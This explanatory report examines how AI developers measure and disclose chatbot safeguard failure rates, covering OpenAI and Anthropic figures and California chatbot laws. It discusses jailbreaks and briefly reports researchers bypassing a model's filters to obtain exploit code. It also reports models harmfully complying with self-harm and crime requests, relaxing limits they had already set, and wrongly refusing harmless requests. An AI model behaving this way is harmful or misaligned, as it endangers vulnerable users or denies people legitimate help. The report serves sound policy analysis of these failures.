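# Should AI developers have to disclose how often their safeguards fail?

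## What a safeguard failure rate measures

Companies that build AI chatbots try to keep them from producing certain outputs, such as encouragement of suicide, instructions for making a weapon, or help breaking into a computer network. A safeguard is anything a developer adds for this purpose, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, or monitoring of accounts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both acknowledge that their safeguards sometimes fail. People disagree about whether developers should have to measure and report how often this happens, and to whom they should report it.

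Much of that dispute depends on what "how often" means. A developer can correctly calculate several failure rates for the same product in the same month, some of them thousands of times larger than others.

### What gets past every layer

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several safeguards behind ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. OpenAI trains the model to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and point to a crisis line. Classifiers, which automatically sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds, then block replies that go against that training. ChatGPT also suggests a break in very long sessions.

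A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage filter against hacking. A probe, which works on the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examines the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. On most interfaces, an older and weaker Claude model answers the blocked request instead.

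Other layers act only after the reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude, just after answering, rates the conversation for possible harm and gives it a priority for human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers read flagged conversations, ban accounts, and notify the police when they see an imminent and credible risk to other people. These measures can't take back a reply the user has already read, but they can prevent further failures by closing the account.

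The residual failure rate is the share of relevant cases in which harmful output reaches the user despite all the safeguards. For example, suppose a chatbot has 1,500 conversations about suicide in a month. The model produces an unsafe reply in 60 of them. A filter catches 45 of these replies, and the other 15 reach the user. The model therefore fails in 4% of the conversations, the filter misses 25% of the unsafe replies, and the residual failure rate is 15 in 1,500, or 1%.

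Calculating that 1% from separate laboratory tests of the model and the filter would be risky. A filter that stops 99% of crudely harmful replies in a test may do much worse on the harmful replies that a well-trained model still produces, since those are likely to be subtle. The whole system therefore needs to be tested together.

Published figures often come from tests that leave out some of a product's safeguards. Anthropic ran the harmful-request tests in the Fable 5.1 system card without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and adding a single layer can change the result substantially. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged the bare model's responses appropriate throughout in 60% of conversations, and in 94% once it added the standing instructions from its own consumer app. The same model can also be sold with different safeguards. Anthropic's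 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A residual failure rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, filters and app, and a figure for the model alone may not describe anything the public uses.

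### Missed harm and false refusal

A safeguard can fail by letting harm through or by blocking a harmless request, which is called a false refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", which contains the word "kill" but is about stopping a computer program.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define a rate for each error:

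- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)
- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe reply | harmful prompt)

The upright bar means "given". The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the chatbot refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that it complies with. Knowing only that a chatbot refuses 8% of requests doesn't give us either rate, because that figure combines harmful and harmless requests.

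Within one system, reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. A classifier has to draw a line somewhere between plainly innocent and plainly dangerous requests, and many requests fall in between. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately builds in a "safety margin" by blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that the filter misses fewer dangerous ones. After outside researchers found a way past the Fable 5 filter in June 2026, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

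*OPIUM* (2026) measured the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding a fixed "refusal" signal to the model's internal activity as it ran cut the share of harmful requests it complied with from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also lowered the share of tricky but harmless prompts it answered in full from 56.3% to 38.4%. With the paper's own, more selective method, the model answered 61.3% of the harmless prompts in full but complied with 27.5% of the harmful requests.

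Better filters can block fewer harmless requests and still catch harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. Within two months, it had rewritten the filter's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer questions were then sent to the weaker model, and that the filter still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

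It is less clear how strong the trade-off is across different companies' models. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study by Cui and colleagues that found a strong rank correlation (0.89) between safety scores and over-refusal rates across 32 systems. Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, at 0.80% and 0.16%, while Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The two studies covered different models, so both results can be right. The most likely explanation is that making any given system more cautious leads to more false refusals, but some systems are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

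A rate of missed harm is hard to judge without knowing how often the safeguard also catches harmless requests. A chatbot that refused every question about chemistry would rarely assist with chemical weapons, but it would also refuse many harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both rates. Their method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

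### Users in distress and users on the attack

People who tell a chatbot they want to die are usually not trying to defeat its safeguards, so the failures happen in ordinary conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline when a user first expressed suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company also found that its classifiers sometimes rated passages as less serious than they were.

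A chatbot's reply to someone in a mental-health crisis can fail because of what it leaves out. A flat refusal, for example, contains no dangerous instructions but may still be a bad answer. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often did not refer people to help.

Someone who wants help with a weapon may deliberately try to make a model's safeguards fail, usually with a jailbreak, an input designed to make the model give help that its safeguards should block. Testers report an attack success rate, the share of such attempts that succeed. The developer wants the model to refuse these requests outright, but they are hard to recognise because a dangerous request can look like a legitimate one. Anthropic's biology announcement notes that making a live vaccine requires scientists to grow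 the pathogen they hope to protect people against.

Failure rates also have to be calculated differently in each setting. People in distress use whatever words come to them, so an average over many of their conversations helps predict how the next one will go. An attacker chooses words to get past the safeguard, learns from each refusal and can share a working method with others, and the success rate depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts. The distinction is not always clear, since a person in crisis may reword a question that the chatbot has just refused.

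### One product, three failure rates

Over the whole month, the invented chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations on all subjects. Of these, 1,500 concern suicide, and in 15 of the 1,500 the user gets an unsafe reply. The developer also runs a challenge test, a set of prompts chosen because models tend to fail on them, and the chatbot fails 9% of them.

| What the developer divides | Failure rate |
|---|---|
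| 15 unsafe replies by the 1,500 conversations about suicide | 1% |
| 15 unsafe replies by all 1,000,000 conversations | 0.0015% |
| Failed prompts by all prompts in the challenge test | 9% |

All three figures are true. The 1% and the 0.0015% describe the same 15 replies but divide them by different totals. The 1% is the relevant number for a parent who wants to know what happens when a teenager brings up suicide. The 0.0015% is the share of the product's entire traffic that goes wrong in this way, so it depends heavily on how much people use the product for other things. Another million conversations about spreadsheets would halve it without making anyone at risk safer.

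Using the smaller denominator, though, requires finding the 1,500 conversations among the million, which is hard to do accurately. Even then, there is more than one way to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common signs of suicidal thinking are both per weekly user and per message, and the two shares differ.

The 9% is a failure rate on hard prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users see failures. OpenAI warns that the error rates from its own challenge tests "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning the real conversations people have with a released product. These tests are useful because they give engineers many failures to study. A million ordinary conversations might contain only fifteen bad replies, while a thousand hard prompts with a 9% failure rate produce 90. Engineers can then run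 the same prompts on the next version to see whether the number drops.

Each of these figures also depends on a grader, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI models as graders and found that they matched well on false refusals but diverged substantially on harmful compliance. In the Fable 5.1 tests, Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively and flagged many replies that discouraged drug use because they went into procedural detail. If a stricter grader reviewed the invented chatbot's month and also failed replies that left out a helpline, the 15 failures might become 45, and the rate would triple to 3% for the same conversations.

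### Rates, counts, single events and harm

The number 15 is a count of failures, so it depends on how many conversations take place as well as on the failure rate. If use of the chatbot grows tenfold and the residual rate stays at 1%, 150 conversations about suicide will go wrong each month. A small competitor with 100 such conversations and a 5% failure rate has only five failures, even though its product is worse.

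An adverse-event report describes one harmful event linked to a product already in use. A family might report that a relative attempted suicide after weeks of talking to the chatbot. Such a report can include details that a rate leaves out, but it has no denominator and doesn't show whether there were 14 other cases or none. The conversation may not be among the 15 counted as failures, because a grader might have passed every reply in it.

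A report of a successful jailbreak also describes a single event. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the bypass and imposed export controls, Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. The report established that a bypass existed but gave no failure rate. The harm was also in dispute, since weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. These criteria measure severity, and a jailbreak that occurred only once could score high on all of them.

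Harm is also separate from the failure rate. The rate is 1% whether none of the 15 people who got an unsafe reply acted on it or one of them did and died. Measuring harm would require finding out what happened after the conversation ended, which the developer's logs mostly don't record.

### What the positions disagree about

Disclosure proposals differ on whether developers could choose when and in what form to publish failure rates, or would be required to publish them by law. They also differ on whether the information would go to the public or only to a regulator or outside auditor. The audience matters more for jailbreaks than for self-harm, because a detailed account of how a safeguard failed may help the next attacker.

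A duty to report failure rates would make a developer disclose the 1%, but not a file on the family's complaint. That would take a separate duty to report individual events, and someone could reasonably support either duty without the other.

Finally, a disclosure rule has to specify whether it covers self-harm, weapons or both, whether it applies to the bare model or the finished product, and whether it counts false refusals as well as missed harm. It also has to specify the denominator, because under a rule that required only "the failure rate", the hypothetical developer could report 0.0015% and fully comply.

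## What AI developers publish about safeguard failures

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how their models respond to suicidal users and to people who ask for help with serious crimes. OpenAI has released estimates from real ChatGPT conversations, but it reports only the percentage by which bad replies fell, not how often they occur. Anthropic gives failure rates with margins of error, but they come from test prompts and simulated conversations.

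### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. It also estimated how much an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had improved the chatbot's replies to these users. In a given week, OpenAI estimated, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI did not say how many people that was, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that is about 1.2 million people.

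The company also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This definition is wider than the one for users, so a message that only hints at suicide counts toward the 0.05% even if its sender isn't among the 1.2 million.

OpenAI then measured the replies in three ways. It estimated that, in real traffic, replies falling short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less frequent since the August version of GPT-5. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about the same subjects, the updated model complied with the guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77%. Clinicians who rated responses found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI used the same three measures for replies about psychosis or mania and about emotional reliance on the chatbot.

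| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Fall in bad replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Failure rate on hard test, before and after | 23%, then 9% | 73%, then 8% | 50%, then 3% |
| Fall in failures on hard test | 61% | 89% | 94% |
| Fall in bad replies against GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

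The failure rates on the hard test are 100% minus OpenAI's compliance scores, and the falls in the next row are calculated from those rates. Failures fell by about as much on the test as in real traffic for self-harm, but much further on the test for the other two subjects. One likely reason is that OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The old model therefore does poorly on them, while the new model may make mistakes that they don't cover, so progress on a hard test can overstate progress with real users.

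OpenAI also built a set of long conversations, where it had earlier admitted that its safeguards weaken. It chose conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, splits its self-harm results into two categories. The updated model avoided unsafe output 93.3% of the time on hard prompts about self-harm intent, up from 87.4% for the August model, and 89.0% of the time on hard prompts about self-harm instructions, up from 80.5%. A language model graded the responses. The main announcement's 77% for the August model is lower than both of that model's scores here, so it can't be their average and must come from different conversations or a stricter standard.

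The addendum also covers crime and extremism. Unsafe output on hard prompts fell from 21.8% to 16.6% for violent wrongdoing and from 28.0% to 20.0% for non-violent wrongdoing, but rose slightly for extremism, from 6.7% to 7.5%.

### The missing starting rate

The 65% fall doesn't tell us how many people got a bad reply about suicide. Let r be the share of the 1.2 million at-risk users who received at least one bad reply in a week before the update. If the fall applies to people in the same way as to replies, the number who received one in a week after the update is:

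1,200,000 × r × 0.35

OpenAI did not publish the rate of bad replies before the update. If it was 20%, the 65% reduction lowered the number of people who got a bad reply each week from 240,000 to 84,000. If it was 1%, the same reduction lowered the number from 12,000 to 4,200.

The failure rate in ordinary conversations should be lower than the automated test's 9%, because the test used hard prompts, but the announcement doesn't show how much lower. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million gives 108,000 people, which is therefore probably too high.

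Even a published failure rate per reply would not give the number of people affected, because someone in distress may exchange many messages with the chatbot. If 1% of replies are bad and failures are independent, a person who receives 20 replies has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ chance, or about 18%, of getting at least one bad reply. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share of people affected smaller.

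The announcement also leaves out how serious the failures were. OpenAI counted every reply that did not "fully comply" with its guidelines, which could include a kind reply that omits a crisis line as well as one that gives instructions for self-harm. A 65% fall would matter much less if it came mostly from fewer missing crisis lines than if it came from fewer replies giving instructions.

OpenAI reported its next improvements in a similar way in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes an update that gives the model short notes about earlier signs of danger, including those from a user's previous conversations. On difficult test cases within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52%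 for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time.

An improvement of 50% could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It could also mean a rise of 50 percentage points, for example from 40% to 90%. OpenAI did publish absolute scores for the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. But readers can't tell from the announcement how often the model still responded unsafely.

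### Hard prompts in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) relies on challenge tests derived from real use, called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI introduced them because its models had scored almost perfectly on several older tests. The company measures the share of conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within its safety policies. It reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all its safety evaluations, and is less likely to refuse harmless requests.

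The word "production" in the name could mislead a reader, so OpenAI repeats its warning that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI also runs these tests without the system-level safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. It does this to make sure that the model itself behaves safely enough, which is reasonable because a developer that relied on its filters might not notice the model getting worse. But the results include harmful replies that a filter would have blocked. Because the prompts are hard and the safeguards are missing, the published error rates should be higher than the rate at which harmful replies reach ordinary users. The same card's jailbreak tests also leave out the production safeguards.

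OpenAI included more of the product in two other sets of tests. One covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI also ran these prompts with a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations, and reports significant gains for Astra on every set.

The other set covers users under 18, and OpenAI ran it with its protections for teenagers switched on. It has six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These tests are closer to what a teenager would encounter in ChatGPT, but they also use some of the hardest examples from real use, and OpenAI attaches the same warning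 to them.

A parent is more likely to read OpenAI's short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), than the system card for the same launch. The overview calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and says that the model applies the limits for under-18s more consistently, but it gives no failure rate for either claim. It also covers the model's own misbehaviour in coding work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol, which is another relative figure without a starting rate.

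### Anthropic's results for Claude

Anthropic publishes absolute rates, as in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5. In one test, each conversation consists of one harmful request and one reply. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the score is the share of replies that did not help with the requested harm. Fable 5 scored 96.94% (a 3.06% failure rate) through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude, and 98.51% (a 1.49% failure rate) in Anthropic's own app, claude.ai.

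Anthropic tested the app with the model's classifiers and its fallback to a weaker model switched on, using a near-final version of the app's standing instructions (its system prompt). The 1.49% is therefore close to a residual failure rate for the finished product, except that it is a percentage of Anthropic's test requests.

Anthropic reports false refusals from the same test areas. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests through the API and 0.49% in the app, where extra safeguards roughly halved the share of harmful requests it missed.

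The self-harm results depend heavily on whether Anthropic tests a single reply or a whole conversation. For the longer test, its policy experts describe an invented user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. The table combines the June results for Fable 5 with results for three other models, which come from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1.

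| Model | Single reply, API | Single reply, app | Whole conversation, API | Whole conversation, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 99.95% | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 100% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 100% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 99.82% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |

Through the API, Fable 5 failed on 0.66% of single prompts about suicide and self-harm but in 42% of the simulated conversations. A conversation gives the model many chances to make a mistake, a single mistake counts as a failure, and the simulated user follows a plan written to test the model. A company that wanted to look safe and a critic could each quote the figure that suited them.

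Anthropic also admitted that Fable 5 had got worse in some respects. It scored 58%, compared with 70% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The margins of error overlap, so chance could explain the difference, but Anthropic called it a regression, and its experts found supporting evidence in the transcripts. The underlying model more often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, an approach that clinicians dispute. It also more often gave users a diagnosis they had not mentioned, such as depression. As before, it sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way of coping or that avoiding professional help made sense. It had improved at responding to hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would ever change.

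Anthropic rewrote the app's system prompt before launch to address these problems. The company reports that the change reduced the substitute suggestions and the diagnoses, and partly reduced the replies that supported avoiding help. It worked less well on replies that described self-harm as effective coping, a problem Anthropic left to consider when training future models.

The new instructions protect only people who use Anthropic's app. A company that builds its own chatbot through the API starts from the model that passed 58% of the conversations, and Anthropic can only encourage it to add similar safeguards. The public therefore can't learn from Anthropic's card how a particular company's chatbot performs.

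The gap between the API and the app is even wider for harmful requests to Fable 5.1. Its failure rate was 5.33% through the API, more than eleven times the 0.47% rate in the app. Through the API, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs.

Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, in longer API conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, but still declined to help with the most dangerous practical steps. The app's instructions narrowed the gaps between the two models.

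Anthropic separately tests how its models behave when they act on a computer, since a failure there can mean carrying out the harmful task. It gave Fable 5.1 a set of 61 malicious requests in its coding tool, Claude Code, and ran each one ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time, and it completed 98.4% of a matching set of legitimate requests. In a second test, of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, Fable 5.1 refused 85.7% and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results don't show how many of these tasks a real customer could have completed.

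Anthropic has continued to publish such results. It posts summaries of selected safety evaluations on its public Transparency Hub, including some for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and refers readers to the full system card for the rest. It also published a card for Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of that card, lists a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness among its contents.

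### What the margins of error cover

The margins in Anthropic's self-harm results make it possible to estimate how small the test was. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of conversations. Fable 5's 58% pass rate and 14-point margin give an n of about 48. If Anthropic calculated its margins this way, the 96% pass rate in the app means that only about two conversations failed.

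In the September card, Anthropic gives Fable 5 an updated score of 100% on self-harm conversations in the app. When a test of n cases produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or roughly 6% for the 48 conversations in this test. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that such failures are rare enough for a product with millions of users.

The margins of error also cover only random variation in which cases were sampled. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 98.51% on single harmful requests in the app, with a margin of 0.14 points. In September, it reported 99.54% for the same model, a change about seven times the original margin, and attributed such differences to routine updates to its evaluations.

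OpenAI gave no margins of error for its October 2025 estimates. It warned that the estimated shares of users and messages might change materially as its methods improved, and it disclosed that the clinicians who graded responses often disagreed.

### Real traffic and absolute rates

The main figures differ in almost everything that determines what a failure rate means.

| Figure | Denominator | Safeguards included | Grading | Margin of error |
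|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 65% fewer bad replies | Real ChatGPT replies, with no rate given | New model and other safeguards in use | OpenAI's guidelines | None |
| OpenAI: 91% compliance | Over 1,000 hard self-harm conversations | The model | Automated | None |
| OpenAI: 52% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o | 630 hard self-harm cases | The model | Clinicians | None |
| Anthropic: Fable 5, 98.51% harmless | Single harmful test requests | Classifiers, fallback model, app instructions | Anthropic's policies | ±0.14 points |
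| Anthropic: Fable 5.1, 99.53% harmless | Single harmful test requests | App instructions only | Anthropic's policies, applied conservatively | ±0.08 points |
| Anthropic: Fable 5, 96% appropriate | Simulated self-harm conversations | Classifiers, fallback model, app instructions | A rubric for self-harm | ±6 points |

Readers can't use OpenAI's 91% and Anthropic's 96% to rank ChatGPT against Claude, because the companies ran different tests. OpenAI tested a model on conversations chosen because they were hard, while Anthropic tested a nearly complete app with simulated users. Each company also wrote its own definition of a good reply. If they swapped tests, either one might come out ahead.

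None of the figures is an absolute failure rate for a deployed product in ordinary use. Anthropic's 1.49% for Fable 5 is absolute and covers most of the product, but readers would need to know how closely the test requests resemble the harmful requests people actually send to turn it into a rate for real users. OpenAI's 65% comes from real use, and readers would need only the starting figure to turn it into an absolute rate.

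OpenAI must have had some estimate of that starting figure, because it could not have calculated the fall without one. There is a reasonable argument for publishing only the fall, which can be accurate even when the rates behind it are not. Suppose OpenAI's detection system finds half of all bad replies, both before and after the update. Both measured failure rates would be half their true value, but the fall would still be 65%.

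But this argument depends on the system missing the same share of bad replies each time, and the update may have changed which kinds of bad reply remained. OpenAI also published absolute estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, while warning that those conversations were difficult to detect and measure. It could have published the failure rate with the same warning.

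## What laws require developers to report

A law can require a company to describe its safeguard protocols, count how often a safeguard acts, report individual incidents, or report how often its safeguards make mistakes. American chatbot laws mostly require companies to describe their protocols. California also requires a count of referrals to crisis lines, and California, New York and the European Union all have rules requiring some developers to report serious incidents. None of these rules requires developers to report a residual failure rate. The European Union requires online platforms to report an error rate for their automated moderation, but it designed that rule for users' posts, not chatbots' replies.

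### Protocols in twelve states

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and referring that person to help. A company usually can't offer its chatbot in the state without one. Some laws require the company to post the protocol on its website, and those in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

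Tobey and colleagues sort the laws' main requirements into four groups: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and not posing as a licensed professional. Reporting results to the state isn't one of the four, but an individual law may require it, as California's does.

A protocol describes what a company intends its chatbot to do. Two companies could post identical protocols even if one company's classifier catches nearly every suicidal message and the other's misses half.

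### How SB 243 lost its count of chatbot behaviour

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the company markets it, and CalMatters (2025) gives ChatGPT as an example of a product the law covers.

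An earlier version would have told the public more about how chatbots behave. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) sets out the text of 3 July 2025, under which a company would have reported two numbers to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year:

- how many times it detected suicidal thoughts in users
- how many times the chatbot itself "brought up suicidal ideation or actions with the user"

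Companies would also have had to undergo regular outside audits and post a summary of the results.

The second number would have measured the chatbot's behaviour by counting the times it raised suicide before the user did, so it could have exposed a product that did this often. But it would not have been a failure rate, because it had no denominator and would have included a chatbot gently asking a despairing user about suicide, as a crisis counsellor might. It would also have left out dangerous advice given after the user raised the subject, which is how the failures OpenAI has acknowledged in long conversations begin.

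Amendments of 4 September 2025 removed both numbers and the audits. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the amended bill, *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), the amendments "replaced third part audits with self-reporting" and lost the bill some of its support. Instead of the two numbers, companies would report how often they had referred users to a crisis service. The Assembly passed the bill six days after the amendments, by 59 votes to 1.

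The analyses written after the amendments don't explain the new count, but an earlier one suggests a likely reason. In July, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) warned that the reporting duty might violate the First Amendment, because a federal appeals court had recently blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of speech. It added that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, was interested in narrowing the duty for this reason. A count of referrals fits that aim because it records the notices a company sends, not what users or chatbots say about suicide.

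That concern doesn't explain why lawmakers also dropped the audits. Trade groups had objected to the cost of the audits, and CalMatters reports that one of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, came to support the bill after the changes. Lawmakers may therefore have dropped the audits to reduce industry opposition, though the analyses don't confirm this.

The change in what companies had to count drew much less attention than the loss of the audits. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, withdrew its support in a letter objecting to weaker protections, new exemptions, the end of outside audits and the wait until July 2027 for the first reports. The letter didn't mention the new count. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), dated a week after the amendments, still quoted a psychiatrists' association praising the bill for making companies report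 detected suicidal thoughts, though the bill no longer required this.

### Why referrals don't show failures

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a company to report three things every year from 1 July 2027:

- the number of crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
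- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

The Office of Suicide Prevention must then post data from the reports online. The first reports will cover 2026.

The report may contain "only the information listed", so a company that wanted to disclose its failure rate would have to publish it elsewhere. The law also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but not to report the results.

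The number of referrals depends on at least three things:

referrals = C × d + F

C is the number of conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts, d is the share of those conversations in which the chatbot notices and makes a referral, and F is the number of referrals it makes to people who weren't suicidal. The formula assumes one referral per conversation. The state receives only the total number of referrals. In the invented example below, F is zero, and referrals rise by half in the second year for one of two reasons.

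| | Conversations about suicide | Share referred | Referrals reported | Conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Second year, with better detection | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Second year, with more users in distress | 15,000 | 60% | 9,000 | 6,000 |

The company would report 9,000 referrals in either version of the second year, even though its chatbot would miss 3,000 fewer people than in the first year if detection improved, and 2,000 more if more users were in distress. Another company could reach 9,000 by showing a hotline number to anyone who mentioned feeling sad.

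A referral also doesn't mean that the rest of the conversation went well. If a chatbot gives a user a hotline number and, two hours later, helps the same user write a suicide note, the conversation appears in the company's report only as one more referral in the total.

The count could still help crisis services estimate how many people chatbots send to them, and a very low number from a very large company would give the state a reason to ask questions. But to judge how well the safeguard works, the state would also need to know how many conversations called for a referral and what the chatbot said in them.

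### What SB 1119 keeps private

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, which brought back outside audits, this time for chatbots that children use. The law leaves SB 243's referral count in place.

From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires the assessment to summarise "the results of any evaluation" of each kind of harm the law covers, including foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. The company must also describe its methods and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, explain why it ran no other tests.

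The assessment could contain a failure rate, but the law doesn't require one. It doesn't specify a test, a denominator or a way of grading replies. A company could write that its chatbot failed 9% of hard prompts about self-harm, or that its tests found the risk acceptably low. The law also doesn't require the company to publish the assessment.

A company with a chatbot already on the market has until 1 January 2029 to complete its first audit and must then have another every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a major change if its own assessment shows that the change would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

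The law requires several documents, and the most detailed ones have the fewest readers. The auditor's report must describe the company's protections for children and its tests of whether they work. If the company measured how often its safeguards failed, the result would most likely appear in this report.

| Document | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Results of the company's own evaluations | The company, and its auditor where needed |
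| Full audit report | Protections, tests of whether they work, departures from the law | The company, and the Attorney General on request and for cause |
| Summary for the state | The auditor's findings on those subjects | The Attorney General |
| High-level summary | The results of the auditor's assessment | The public, on the company's website |
| Child safety policy | How the company tries to prevent harm | The public, on the company's website |

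Any full report the Attorney General obtains stays confidential, but the office can use it to enforce the law. The company may remove trade secrets and private information about individuals before handing over the report. The company also writes the summary for the state, and one of its officers must attest that the summary is accurate.

The Attorney General doesn't have to publish anything about the audits. By 2028, the office must give consumers a way to submit complaints about companion chatbots, but the law doesn't require it to publish or count the complaints.

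The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes an earlier draft, from April, under which the Attorney General would have published an annual report with a summary of each audit and "data on compliance rates and deficiencies". Those rates would have measured how well companies followed the law, not how often their chatbots gave harmful replies.

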